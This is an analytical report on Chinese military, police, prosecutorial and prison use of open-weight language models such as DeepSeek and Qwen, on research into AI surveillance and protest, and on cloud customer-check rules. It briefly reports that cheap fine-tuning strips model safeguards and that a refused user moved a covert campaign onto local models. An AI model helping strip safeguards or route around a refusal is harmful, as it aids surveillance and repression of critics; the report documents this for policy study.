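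The chosen model was not trained on the force's case files, so engineers usually add a search program that finds the passages most relevant to a detective's question and adds them to the model's input. This method, called retrieval, doesn't change the model's weights, so a report that an officer files in the morning can inform an answer that afternoon. The model can also write database queries for other software to run. An officer could then ask in ordinary Chinese which cars passed two checkpoints on the same night, without knowing how the database works.

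If the answers are still poor, the force can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the force's own examples, such as a few thousand old case files paired with the summaries that officers wrote. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing, so engineers often freeze the weights and train a small addition instead, which often needs only one server. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, they replace a table of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are much thinner tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows, the engineers train 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in W.

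Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing harmful requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wrote in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing could strip the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Finally, the force can run the finished tool on a network with no internet connection. Engineers bring in the weights on a drive, and the questions and answers stay in the building.

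### What the developer can see

If a military unit ran one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on an isolated network, Alibaba could not see how the unit used it and would have no account to close. Airbnb similarly runs customised Qwen models for customer support on servers in the United States, and Alibaba receives none of the customers' questions. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it had neither paid a Chinese model developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

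The website that hosts the weights may record a download, but whoever downloads a model can adapt it, rename it and pass it on. A licence can forbid military use, but the developer can act on a breach only if it finds out about it. This gives users privacy, but nobody repairs or improves their copy for them. To get a better model, they have to download one and repeat the work of connecting, fine-tuning and testing it.

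In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers at Chinese military institutions had built a question-answering tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Meta's Llama model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the work was unauthorised. The evidence came from a paper the researchers had published, which did not specify whether anyone had put the tool into service.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users were debugging and promoting a social media monitoring tool. According to the users' sales pitches, the tool sent Chinese security services live reports on protests in Western countries. It appeared to run on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so Meta had no record of its use. OpenAI found out about the tool only because its developers had asked ChatGPT for help.

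### What the Chinese military asked for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) explicitly asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models in dozens of notices on its own procurement platform over about six months of 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Such notices are good evidence of what a buyer wants, because the buyer writes them to attract bids. The platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, so those naming DeepSeek were far fewer than one in 10,000. But buyers don't have to name a model, and the PLA probably keeps its most sensitive purchases off the platform.

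The House committees collected further examples for their November 2026 report. IANS described five of them:

| Date | What the military wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models on an office network, for staff to adapt to local use | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models for developing software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax's models |
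| 2 July 2026 | Local help with writing and checking medical records and with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
| 10 July 2026 | A training range for cyber operations, including "intelligent attack" | DeepSeek |

The May document was a request for comments, which normally comes before a tender. The medical notice was for something any hospital might want. None of the five documents shows that the PLA has used a model in an operation, and the committees did not identify any live operation involving DeepSeek. Several notices name more than one model family, which suggests that the military mainly wants models it can run on its own machines and is not tied to one developer.

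A Chinese developer might in any case be willing to help. The committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. If Zhipu's engineers were advising the unit, they could tell it things it would not learn from downloading a model, such as which training examples to use.

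### What it bought

Some of the PLA's requests have led to contracts. The Jamestown Foundation found that private companies had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA, perhaps because they adapt faster than state-owned firms. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private northern Chinese company that is eligible for classified work. Its machines run mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips. Much of its revenue appears to come from tens of millions of yuan in defence contracts for AI hardware.

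A contract is stronger evidence than a notice because the military has committed money to it. But a hardware contract shows only that the buyer will own machines that can run a model, and is little evidence of how its staff use them. If 100 Trust delivered what it advertises, the PLA could run a Chinese model on Chinese chips without buying an American model or chips.

PLA researchers say one reason they choose DeepSeek is that its models need so little computing that advanced reasoning can run on Chinese chips that are behind the best foreign ones. According to one paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, training DeepSeek's models takes roughly 40% less energy than training models of GPT-4's class. Another study put DeepSeek's size at about an eighth of GPT-4's. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or energy use when it released the model, so both figures probably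 rest on guesses about GPT-4.

Some weapons designers use DeepSeek in their work. In May 2025 a director at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using it and praised its potential for aeronautical research. This use is closer to how a civilian engineer uses a chatbot than to putting a model in a weapon.

### Police announcements and pilots

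Chinese police have been less visible than the army in public tenders for DeepSeek, but they have announced many projects. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) collects examples for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that its City Brain, a system that combines data from across the city, had added DeepSeek-R1 to help process data. Many local public security bureaus made similar announcements that year, which mentioned predicting risks, dispatching officers and analysing data.

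The police of Weiyuan, a county in the western province of Gansu, gave more detail than most forces. They wrote on WeChat in February 2025 that their DeepSeek platform drew on video feeds and other sensors, and could "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics" to help deploy officers. DeepSeek's R1 model reads only text, so if they used it, other software would have had to recognise the vehicles first and describe them in text. R1 could then compare these records and suggest where to send a patrol.

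Weiyuan's post appeared within weeks of R1's release, which left little time to build and test a police system. Local officials also had a political reason to act quickly, since President Xi Jinping met DeepSeek's founder at a symposium that month. An announcement like this shows that a bureau had connected a model to some system, or wanted to appear to have done so, but it is much weaker evidence that officers relied on the result.

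Hangzhou's police could already find people without a language model. In 2020 their earlier system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes, according to a police newspaper that Ryan and colleagues cited. DeepSeek would have added nothing to the face match, but it might help with paperwork for an arrest, such as combining old case notes or drafting the incident report.

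The Jamestown Foundation found Chinese police pilots in which DeepSeek integrates case data, writes incident reports and advises officers on the spot. It judged that most police applications were still pilots and said police mostly use DeepSeek for basic tasks such as drafting documents. The claim about basic tasks is plausible, but Jamestown's source for it is Minxin Pei's *The Sentinel State*, a 2024 book that predates the 2025 wave of police announcements. ASPI separately concluded that the use of generative AI in city brains was at a relatively early stage. Nobody has published figures on how often officers use these tools.

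### Prosecutors, prisons and courts

Prosecutors have described their systems more fully. Shanghai's prosecution service began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023, then added another model in 2024 and DeepSeek in March 2025, according to Ryan and colleagues. The system reviews evidence and recommends sentences. If a prosecutor prefers probation when the system recommends prison, or wants to drop a case the system recommends pursuing, the prosecutor has to explain why and complete an approval form for a superior.

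A busy prosecutor can avoid this paperwork by agreeing with the model, so even an advisory system could push decisions towards harsher outcomes. The available description does not show how much DeepSeek contributes to the recommendations and how much the older models do. Prosecutors in the southern province of Guizhou also began using DeepSeek in 2025 and have promoted it enthusiastically.

In March 2025 the prison administration of Fujian province announced that it was using the same model, DeepSeek, to build a "knowledge graph" of criminals in its custody from their personal characteristics, communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments. A knowledge graph maps connections, much as IBM's i2 does, and a language model can help build one by extracting names and relationships from letters or interview transcripts. The administration wanted to use the data to predict trends and choose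 "precise management and control strategies" for prisoners.

A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan announced a similar use. Its platform combines files, conversation records and behavioural data, and gives staff live warnings of "abnormal emotional fluctuations", so an inmate could attract attention for being upset without breaking any rule. Both accounts come from the institutions themselves, and neither shows how accurate the output is or how often staff act on it.

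The evidence that courts use open-weight models is much weaker. In 2022 China's Supreme People's Court told all courts to develop a competent AI system by 2025, but insisted that AI would never make rulings. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, had deployed Spark, a language model from the Chinese company iFlyTek. The company also built Shanghai's 206 System, which assesses how dangerous a suspect is and has linked police, prosecutors and courts since 2019. ASPI's report does not show that either Spark or the 206 System depends on downloadable weights. Institutions can also buy a system to run locally instead of downloading open weights. Baidu, for instance, sells a censorship platform that customers can install on their own servers.

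Chinese officials also want to monitor communication in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly for this, since developers see little profit in serving such small groups. The state is therefore funding its own models. A national laboratory at Minzu University is building some of them for platforms that scan text, audio and video for dissent or religious activity, Ryan told Inter Press Service in *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*. A free general-purpose model therefore saves police less work in monitoring the people whom the Xinjiang platform targeted than it does elsewhere in China.

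### The status reports that reached ChatGPT

The best evidence of regular use comes from an operation against critics of the Chinese government, which came to light through another mistake. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

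The status reports described a sustained effort to silence critics in China and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The staff also ran AI models, most of them Chinese, on their own machines. CyberScoop named DeepSeek as one of these models and wrote that the group had probably used a model other than ChatGPT to prepare the campaign against Takaichi. The security site HEAL Security listed the local models as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which locates objects in pictures. Staff reportedly used them to monitor and profile targets and to create content.

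Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, who leads the investigation for OpenAI, telling reporters that the work was "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". Unlike a tender or a press release, the status reports describe work in progress, and their author had no reason to expect outsiders to read them. But officials do exaggerate in reports to their superiors. OpenAI's investigators could check the public side of the campaign, and found its hashtag on several websites. They could not examine the local models, so the account of what those models did comes from the user.

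The case also shows that a hosted model's refusal has limited effect when the user has another model. OpenAI could refuse the request and later study the account, but it could not stop the campaign, because the campaign's staff had local models and could write posts themselves.

### Using closed models to train local ones

Some Chinese military researchers use closed American models to prepare training examples for models whose weights they have. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including a collection from the Jamestown Foundation, and found widespread distillation, in which engineers train a small model on the outputs of a large one (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026). Distillation requires the small model's weights, which the researchers can get by downloading an open-weight model.

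In a 2025 paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wrote that models run by outside companies were unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to do the same job entirely inside military networks. OpenAI might have noticed the requests for summaries, but it cannot observe the finished tool.

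Another paper, more directly about surveillance, came from the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry. Researchers there used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for a program that sorts text for social media monitoring and content moderation. Anthropic said that it does not offer Claude commercially in China and monitors for violations of its policies. It also warned that models distilled from another model's output may lose the original's safeguards. That loss hardly matters for a text sorter, because it only applies labels and does not handle requests that safeguards would block.

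Distillation also makes models small enough to run on equipment in the field. In 2024 the National University of Defense Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video after losing contact with its operators. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on battlefield hardware in simulated operations at sea. These are experiments, and research papers are weaker evidence of adoption than the contracts.

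### Doubts inside the army and police

Work from the PLA's artillery and air defence academy, summarised by the Jamestown Foundation, found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous machines. It described DeepSeek's V3 as more compact but weaker at reasoning, and sometimes prone to dangerous tactical advice such as "over-aggressive target assignments". The size comparison is wrong, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and both have 671 billion weights. But the criticism of V3's advice does not depend on size, and dangerous advice is a serious fault in a model that helps choose targets.

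Defence institutes that tested the models found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. They also noted that the tests had too few examples for firm conclusions. Inconsistent response times and results matter more to an army than to an office, because a commander may need an answer within seconds over a connection that an enemy is jamming.

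Other writers worry that, because anyone can download the weights, an opponent could test thousands of misleading inputs on its own copy until one works, then use it in the field. They also fear data leaks and worry that commanders will follow recommendations whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Supporters of DeepSeek have proposed a system of verification, watermarks that trace a model's use, and stricter log-ins. Watermarks and log-ins could help the PLA find out who misused a model, but they would not improve the model's advice.

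Police authors acknowledge problems with data security, bias and transparency, though much of their writing is promotional. An article in the *Journal of Guangzhou Police College* presented DeepSeek as a way to strengthen data-driven policing and "stability maintenance", the official term for preventing unrest. Still, open discussion of bias is an improvement on Xinjiang in 2017, where superiors told officers that computers cannot lie. The published papers are a poor guide to whether an officer in a county bureau could safely reject a model's suggestion.

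### Outside China

Police forces elsewhere could adopt the same models just as easily, but there is little public evidence of specific cases. Ryan told Inter Press Service that Chinese companies have installed surveillance and "safe city" systems in more than 100 countries, with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the largest recipients. A supplier could add an open-weight language model to such a system in a software update. Ryan also argued that China spreads its censorship norms when its developers release models openly, because programmers around the world build on them. Neither point shows that a particular foreign police force uses one of these models. A force that does may never have to name the model in a tender, because it is free and a supplier can include it in a product under another name.

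## How much do these components add to repression?

Police can install foreign chips or a downloaded model and still detain only the people they would have detained anyway. Export bans and customer checks are worthwhile only if the components let police do more than they otherwise could.

### Fewer people watching more

One reason to expect a large effect is that surveillance used to require a very large staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed 91,000 full-time officers, about 0.6% of the population. China would need 8.4 million to match that share, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), which discusses political scientist Minxin Pei's book of the same name. China's main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000.

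Weber (2025) noted in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that even the Stasi gathered more information than its analysts could process. Weber thinks electronic records and AI have made processing it trivially easy. For example, police could use a recent language model to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie.

Rulers who need fewer officers also depend less on those officers' willingness to obey. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay quoted by Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people carrying out their orders will tolerate, and that AI could remove that limit. This is a forecast. According to Weber, Chinese police robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone. Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers while it was building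 its platform.

### Face recognition and protest in China

The most careful measurement is in *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The four economists collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, along with about three million government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts between those firms and police or other security bodies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

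The economists tracked each prefecture, the level of government below the province, by quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures vary), security bodies' purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so officials seem to have been reacting to the unrest.

Finding out whether the purchases worked is harder. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if face recognition caused protests. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police cannot control. They predicted each prefecture's unrest from its local weather and from whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether conditions equally favourable to protest led to less unrest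 in places that already had more AI.

They did. In the basic version of the calculation, the effect of favourable weather on unrest is

0.918 − 0.227 × A,

where A is the amount of AI that local security bodies have already bought, in standard deviations above the average. In an average prefecture the effect is 0.918. In one with a standard deviation more AI it is 0.691, about a quarter lower. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that the gain comes from the software and the processors that run it.

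AI bought by public bodies other than the police, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect on unrest. This makes it less likely that prefectures that buy a lot of AI have fewer protests simply because they are better governed. Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying face recognition, and more of their recruits went into desk jobs, as one would expect if the software were replacing patrols.

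The main estimate is not very precise. The basic version narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level, although it reaches it once the economists allow for differences in population. Police did not control the weather, but they did choose how much AI to buy, and those that bought the most may also have recruited more informants, which would not appear in the contracts. The economists wrote that they do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their data also end before police began using large language models.

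The study measures the effect of complete systems from Chinese firms. Many of those systems may have contained American chips, but the study did not sort the contracts by chip, so its result cannot be attributed to Nvidia or Intel.

### Sales to other governments

Security contracts also helped Chinese firms grow. After winning a first contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

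The same economists later studied those exports in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). They counted 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements and news reports. China accounted for 250 and the United States for 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for wealth, distance and trade in other advanced technologies. American sales had no such bias.

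Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese deal that year. These countries also bought more Chinese weapons in those years, but not more American surveillance AI. Mature democracies did not respond to unrest in this way.

It is much less clear how much the imports helped these governments. Among the 21 countries that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy (4.7%). Among the 23 that bought less, five did (21.7%). With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about one time in nine. Governments that buy surveillance AI during unrest are probably also the most determined to stay in power, and might have stayed in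 power without it. Beraja and colleagues also suggest that the imports and the decline of elections may both result from a government's move towards tighter control.

### The labour behind the cameras

Pei doubts that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on technology. In an interview with China Leadership Monitor (2024), he called labour and organisation its backbone. He estimated from local yearbooks that China has between 9.8 and 15.4 million ordinary informants, most of them unpaid, and that two police and Party blacklists cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people. Around politically sensitive dates, officials may assign five people to watch one important target.

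At five watchers each, covering everyone on the blacklists would take between 36 and 64 million people. Officials therefore have to reserve the teams for a few targets and watch the others using fewer people. Informants are one option, but Pei said in Cheung's *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024) that only about 3% of what they report concerns political opponents. Another option is phone tracking. Pei told Cheung that when someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai, the Shanghai police know where they are as soon as they switch on their phone, and that this makes the system much more powerful than the Stasi. His argument therefore allows for technology having a large effect, provided there are people to act on what it finds.

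Pei also thinks people can easily defeat the technology by wearing a mask or wrapping their phone in foil. The point about masks may be out of date, because Henan's police were already asking in 2021 for cameras that could cope with them. His point about cost is stronger. Face-recognition cameras stop working if nobody cleans the dust off them, and local governments, which pay about 85% of China's domestic security bill, are short of money.

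Importing the equipment does not give a government an organization like the Chinese Communist Party, and Pei expects buyers to gain some capability but much less control than China has. He is probably right that a weak state will gain little if AI mainly makes informants and police more productive. But weak states have the most to gain if AI replaces those people, and Weber expects more replacement as drones and robots take over patrols. The fall in police hiring in China gives his view some support, but China already had millions of informants.

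### What surveillance fails to foresee

Pei told Cheung that the system watches known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. A crowd can become a problem for the authorities even if nobody in it is on a blacklist. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan took up cycling 65 kilometres by night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, many of them to eat dumplings for breakfast. Weber recounted that the authorities had weeks to watch them with cameras and drones, but the size of the rides still surprised officials, who abruptly shut them down that November.

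Repression can also spoil the data that a prediction system needs. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) discusses the researcher Eddie Yang's work on this. People who fear punishment stop saying what they think, so a model trained on their posts learns mostly what they consider safe to write. This seriously weakens software that tries to predict unrest from opinion, but it doesn't protect people whose faces are already in a police database.

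Citizens have digital tools too. Joshi and Feldstein point to Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters used smartphones and social media to organise against corruption and forced their leaders from office. In Hungary, new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. Phones and social media played a larger part in these cases than AI did, and none of the three governments controlled what people could post as tightly as China does. The cases are therefore better evidence that surveillance can fail than that AI helps citizens and governments equally.

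### An error calculation

Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 passers-by, of whom 100 are wanted. The software catches 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted (100 people) | 90 | 10 |
| Not wanted (999,900 people) | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

Only 90 of the roughly 1,090 alerts, or about 8%, are correct. The software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, but there are almost 10,000 innocent people for each wanted one. If 10,000 of the passers-by were wanted, the same software would produce 9,000 correct alerts and 990 false ones, so about 90% would be correct.

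An error rate of 0.1% is a realistic planning figure. Britain's Home Office set it as the target for a 2025 trial at the port of Holyhead, though the trial recorded no false alerts among about 7,500 faces, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. London's police now have a much lower rate. Their cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year and produced ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%, while the deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. South West Londoner reported that 87.5% of London's alerts in 2020 were false, which is close to the 92% in the example.

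A low error rate in facial recognition doesn't help much if few of the people scanned are wanted. In 2026 the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got a single alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

London's police also search for relatively few people. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists watchlists of about 16,800 people. At the same settings, a list as long as China's blacklists would produce roughly 430 to 760 times as many false alerts, or 1,300 to 2,300 per million passers-by, which is slightly worse than in the example. Police could reduce the number by searching shorter local lists or requiring a closer match.

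An officer can check a face match against an identity card but has no such check on a prediction that someone will cause unrest. If police detain the person first, nobody learns whether the prediction was right.

### Who pays for the false alerts

Courts give police a reason to care about the 1,000 innocent people. In February 2024, London officers stopped Shaun Thompson after a false match and held him for 30 minutes, although he showed them several identity documents. Thompson and the campaign group Big Brother Watch took the force to court. The force won, and the court found its safeguards clear and effective, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. Under one of those safeguards, trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. A force with eleven false alerts for every correct one would have found its policy much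 harder to defend, so it would have had good reason to tighten the settings even if more wanted people got away.

A state that is willing to detain innocent people can instead loosen the software's settings. If it did so to catch 99 of the 100 wanted people, the software might flag 1% of everyone else. That would mean about 10,000 false alerts, and fewer than one alert in 100 would be right. The state would detain 9,000 more innocent people to catch nine more wanted ones. An independent court would probably not accept that, but a ruler might if those nine seemed dangerous enough. Police in Xinjiang did detain most of the people their platform flagged.

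A system can frighten people even when most of its alerts are wrong. In the original example, an opponent of the government has a 90% chance of being flagged, and an innocent person has a 0.1% chance. Someone deciding whether to join the opposition would compare those two figures and have a strong reason to stay out. The share of alerts that are correct, 8%, matters mainly to the people whom police wrongly stop.

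But even a ruler who cares nothing for the innocent has limited cells and guards, and must worry about public anger. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the resulting trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Loose settings sweep up innocent people and provoke a backlash, while strict ones miss real opponents. They argue that better engineering cannot remove the problem because real threats are rare, citizens adapt, and local officials manipulate the figures Beijing uses to judge them. They expect governments to swing between tightening and sudden loosening, which they call "threshold whiplash".

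Their main example is China's zero-covid policy, which Beijing largely abandoned on 7 December 2022 after protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper. The example is imperfect because the lockdowns confined whole cities, so people were angry at a policy that affected nearly everyone, and a more accurate algorithm would not have satisfied them. The detentions in Xinjiang mostly affected minorities and set off no comparable protests elsewhere in China. The backlash against false alerts probably depends less on how many there are than on whether other people are willing to protest for those wrongly flagged.

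Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe a "panopticon bluff", in which a government benefits because people believe its system sees everything. According to the University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, they advise democracy activists to explain how such systems work and where they fail, so that people fear them less. That could help people who overestimate the technology, but it could also get someone arrested if the system works better than the activists thought.

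### What would have happened without the foreign part?

Even if a surveillance system clearly increases repression, a foreign chip inside it may have added very little. The chip's contribution is the difference between what the state did and what it would have done without it. The state might otherwise have bought a substitute, waited for one, hired more people or given up part of the plan.

Buyers of complete systems seem to have had a choice of suppliers. Only three of the 23 American firms in the export data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced bans on sales to autocracies, police or governments, the first in 2018. Beraja and colleagues found much the same pattern of Chinese exports before 2018, so the bans do not explain why autocracies buy from China. Chips may be harder to replace than complete systems, since a Chinese camera network can depend on an American processor.

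A delay could still have mattered. The estimate in *AI-tocracy* implies that if losing foreign chips had left a prefecture with a fifth of a standard deviation less AI, favourable weather would have had about a 5% larger effect on unrest. That change is small for one prefecture in one quarter, but it would add up over many prefectures and several years. The effect would shrink as substitutes appeared, as Chinese chips did after the American listings.

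Without the technology, a government might also become more violent. Pei distinguishes preventive repression, which stops people before they act, from repression after they act, as at Tiananmen in 1989. He told China Leadership Monitor that if surveillance deteriorates, the Party can always use harsher methods. An export ban could therefore leave more people free to organise but expose some of them to worse treatment. A study that counted only cameras or protests would not measure that treatment.

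Losing bids, which China's procurement database includes for some contracts, could help show what a substitute would have cost. If the runner-up offered an equivalent system with Chinese chips for 10% more, a ban on the foreign chips would have raised the police force's costs by about 10%. If nobody offered one, the force would probably have had to wait or buy a weaker system.

Researchers could measure how long a chip ban delays surveillance projects by comparing projects that needed the banned chip with similar projects that did not, before and after the ban. They would need the dates on which the systems started working, because a signed contract may not be fulfilled for months. American officials chose whom to target partly based on records of abuse, so the two groups might have differed even without the ban. A sudden worldwide shortage of one chip would be a better test, because nobody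 would have chosen which police forces it affected.

To connect a delay to the people harmed, researchers would need police files that give the reason for each detention. If the reason in most files was an informant's report or an arrest quota, the police could have made most of those arrests without the software. If it was a face match or an automatic alert, researchers could check whether detentions fell when the system was down. Such files are secret unless someone leaks them, whereas some of the losing bids are already in the finance ministry's database.

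## Can customer checks stop a surveillance agency from buying or renting AI?

A seller that wants to keep its chips or servers away from a surveillance agency first has to know who its customers are. Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and since 2021 American officials have tried to place a similar duty on cloud companies. A provider can use these know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out who is renting its servers, but they are much less useful for finding out what the customer will do with them. Most police forces also aren't on any list of customers to refuse.

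### What a check involves

Suppose a company registered in Dubai wants to rent several hundred GPUs to analyse video. The provider first collects the company's name, address, telephone number and means of payment. It then checks these details, for instance by comparing a registration certificate with the official company register. A match shows that the company exists and that the person opening the account probably represents it.

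To find a customer's real owner, the provider asks who holds the shares. If the shareholders are companies, it asks who owns them, and continues until it reaches people or a government. A 2024 US proposal would have defined a real owner as anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. If five partners each owned 20%, none would reach the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to judge which of them had substantial control.

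The provider next compares the names it has found with official lists, such as the Entity List. A Chinese company may use several English names, so the software has to accept near matches. An employee then has to rule out the false ones.

The provider asks what the servers are for only at this point. The Dubai company might answer "retail analytics". The provider can compare that answer with the company's website, its past contracts and the size of the order, but it relies heavily on what the customer chooses to say.

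After opening the account, the provider watches for changes, such as new shareholders or a sudden jump in use. If the Dubai company's administrators start logging in from Urumqi, the provider has reason to ask more questions. It can report a suspicion to the authorities, close the account, or both.

*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that many countries require banks to vet customers and report suspicious transactions to fight money laundering and terrorist financing. Such checks are easier for banks than for cloud companies for two reasons. A bank handles the payments it is worried about and can see who sent how much to whom, whereas a cloud company mostly sees hours of use and quantities of data. Money laundering is also a crime almost everywhere, while state surveillance is usually legal where it happens, so the local authorities a cloud company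 would ask about a suspicious customer might themselves be the customer.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud companies began as a measure against hackers. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers linked to Russia had broken into American government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. President Trump responded in January 2021 by ordering the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The work stalled early in the Biden administration amid objections from industry. In October 2023, President Biden added a second aim, to learn when foreigners rented American servers to train large AI models.

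The department put both aims into a proposed rule in January 2024. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), hackers could rent a server, abandon it and quickly rent another, and foreign resellers might keep no record of their customers. Companies had told the department that providers collected no standard set of customer information, though they normally required an email address and a way to pay.

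The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, available in full in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, would have required American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify each foreign customer and its owners before opening an account, even for a free trial. Providers would also have had to log the internet addresses from which customers managed their accounts, and keep the records for at least two years after an account closed. Foreign resellers would have had to make the same checks. If an American provider knew that a reseller had not corrected its failures, the provider would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

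Providers would also have had to report any deal that could let a foreigner train a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Allison and Triolo listed what such a report would contain, including the expected computing power, the start and end dates and the customer's security record. They noted that the provider would have to get much of this from the customer. A police force that downloads a finished model and runs it on rented servers would not appear in these reports, because it isn't training a model.

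The rule would also have been a poor fit for surveillance in other ways. The minimum information that providers would have had to collect did not include the customer's purpose. The rule's "red flags" were signs of malicious cyber activity, meaning attempts to damage or break into computers, networks or the information on them. The department could have ordered providers to refuse particular customers or countries, but only because of such activity. A police force that runs face recognition on its own cameras is not attacking anyone's computers, so a provider could have hosted its system and still followed the rule.

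Officials hoped to finish the rule by the end of 2024. It was still a proposal when AGORA collected its copy in March 2025, and the department appears not to have finalised or formally withdrawn it since. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but left Trump's own order on identity checks in place.

### What happened in Congress

Members of Congress tried four times between September 2024 and September 2025 to stop Chinese companies from renting the advanced chips they could not buy, and failed each time, according to the Associated Press. More than 100 lobbyists for technology companies and their trade associations tried to influence the proposals. Nvidia argued that continued bans on American computing would only help foreign competitors. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, blamed the lack of progress largely on the companies' money.

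Wyden may be right, but lobbying disclosures show which bills a lobbyist worked on, not what the lobbyist asked for or whether anyone changed a vote. Eleven weeks after the Associated Press published its account, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, so the earlier proposals did not fail for lack of support there.

Scott Wise, an export-control lawyer, explained after the January 2026 vote that BIS had not treated cloud computing as an export for nearly twenty years. The bill would let BIS require licences when foreigners use controlled items over a network, and punish companies that break the rules. It would not itself require anyone to check customers, and BIS would have to write that rule later. Even so, cloud companies would need some way to know who their customers were in order to comply.

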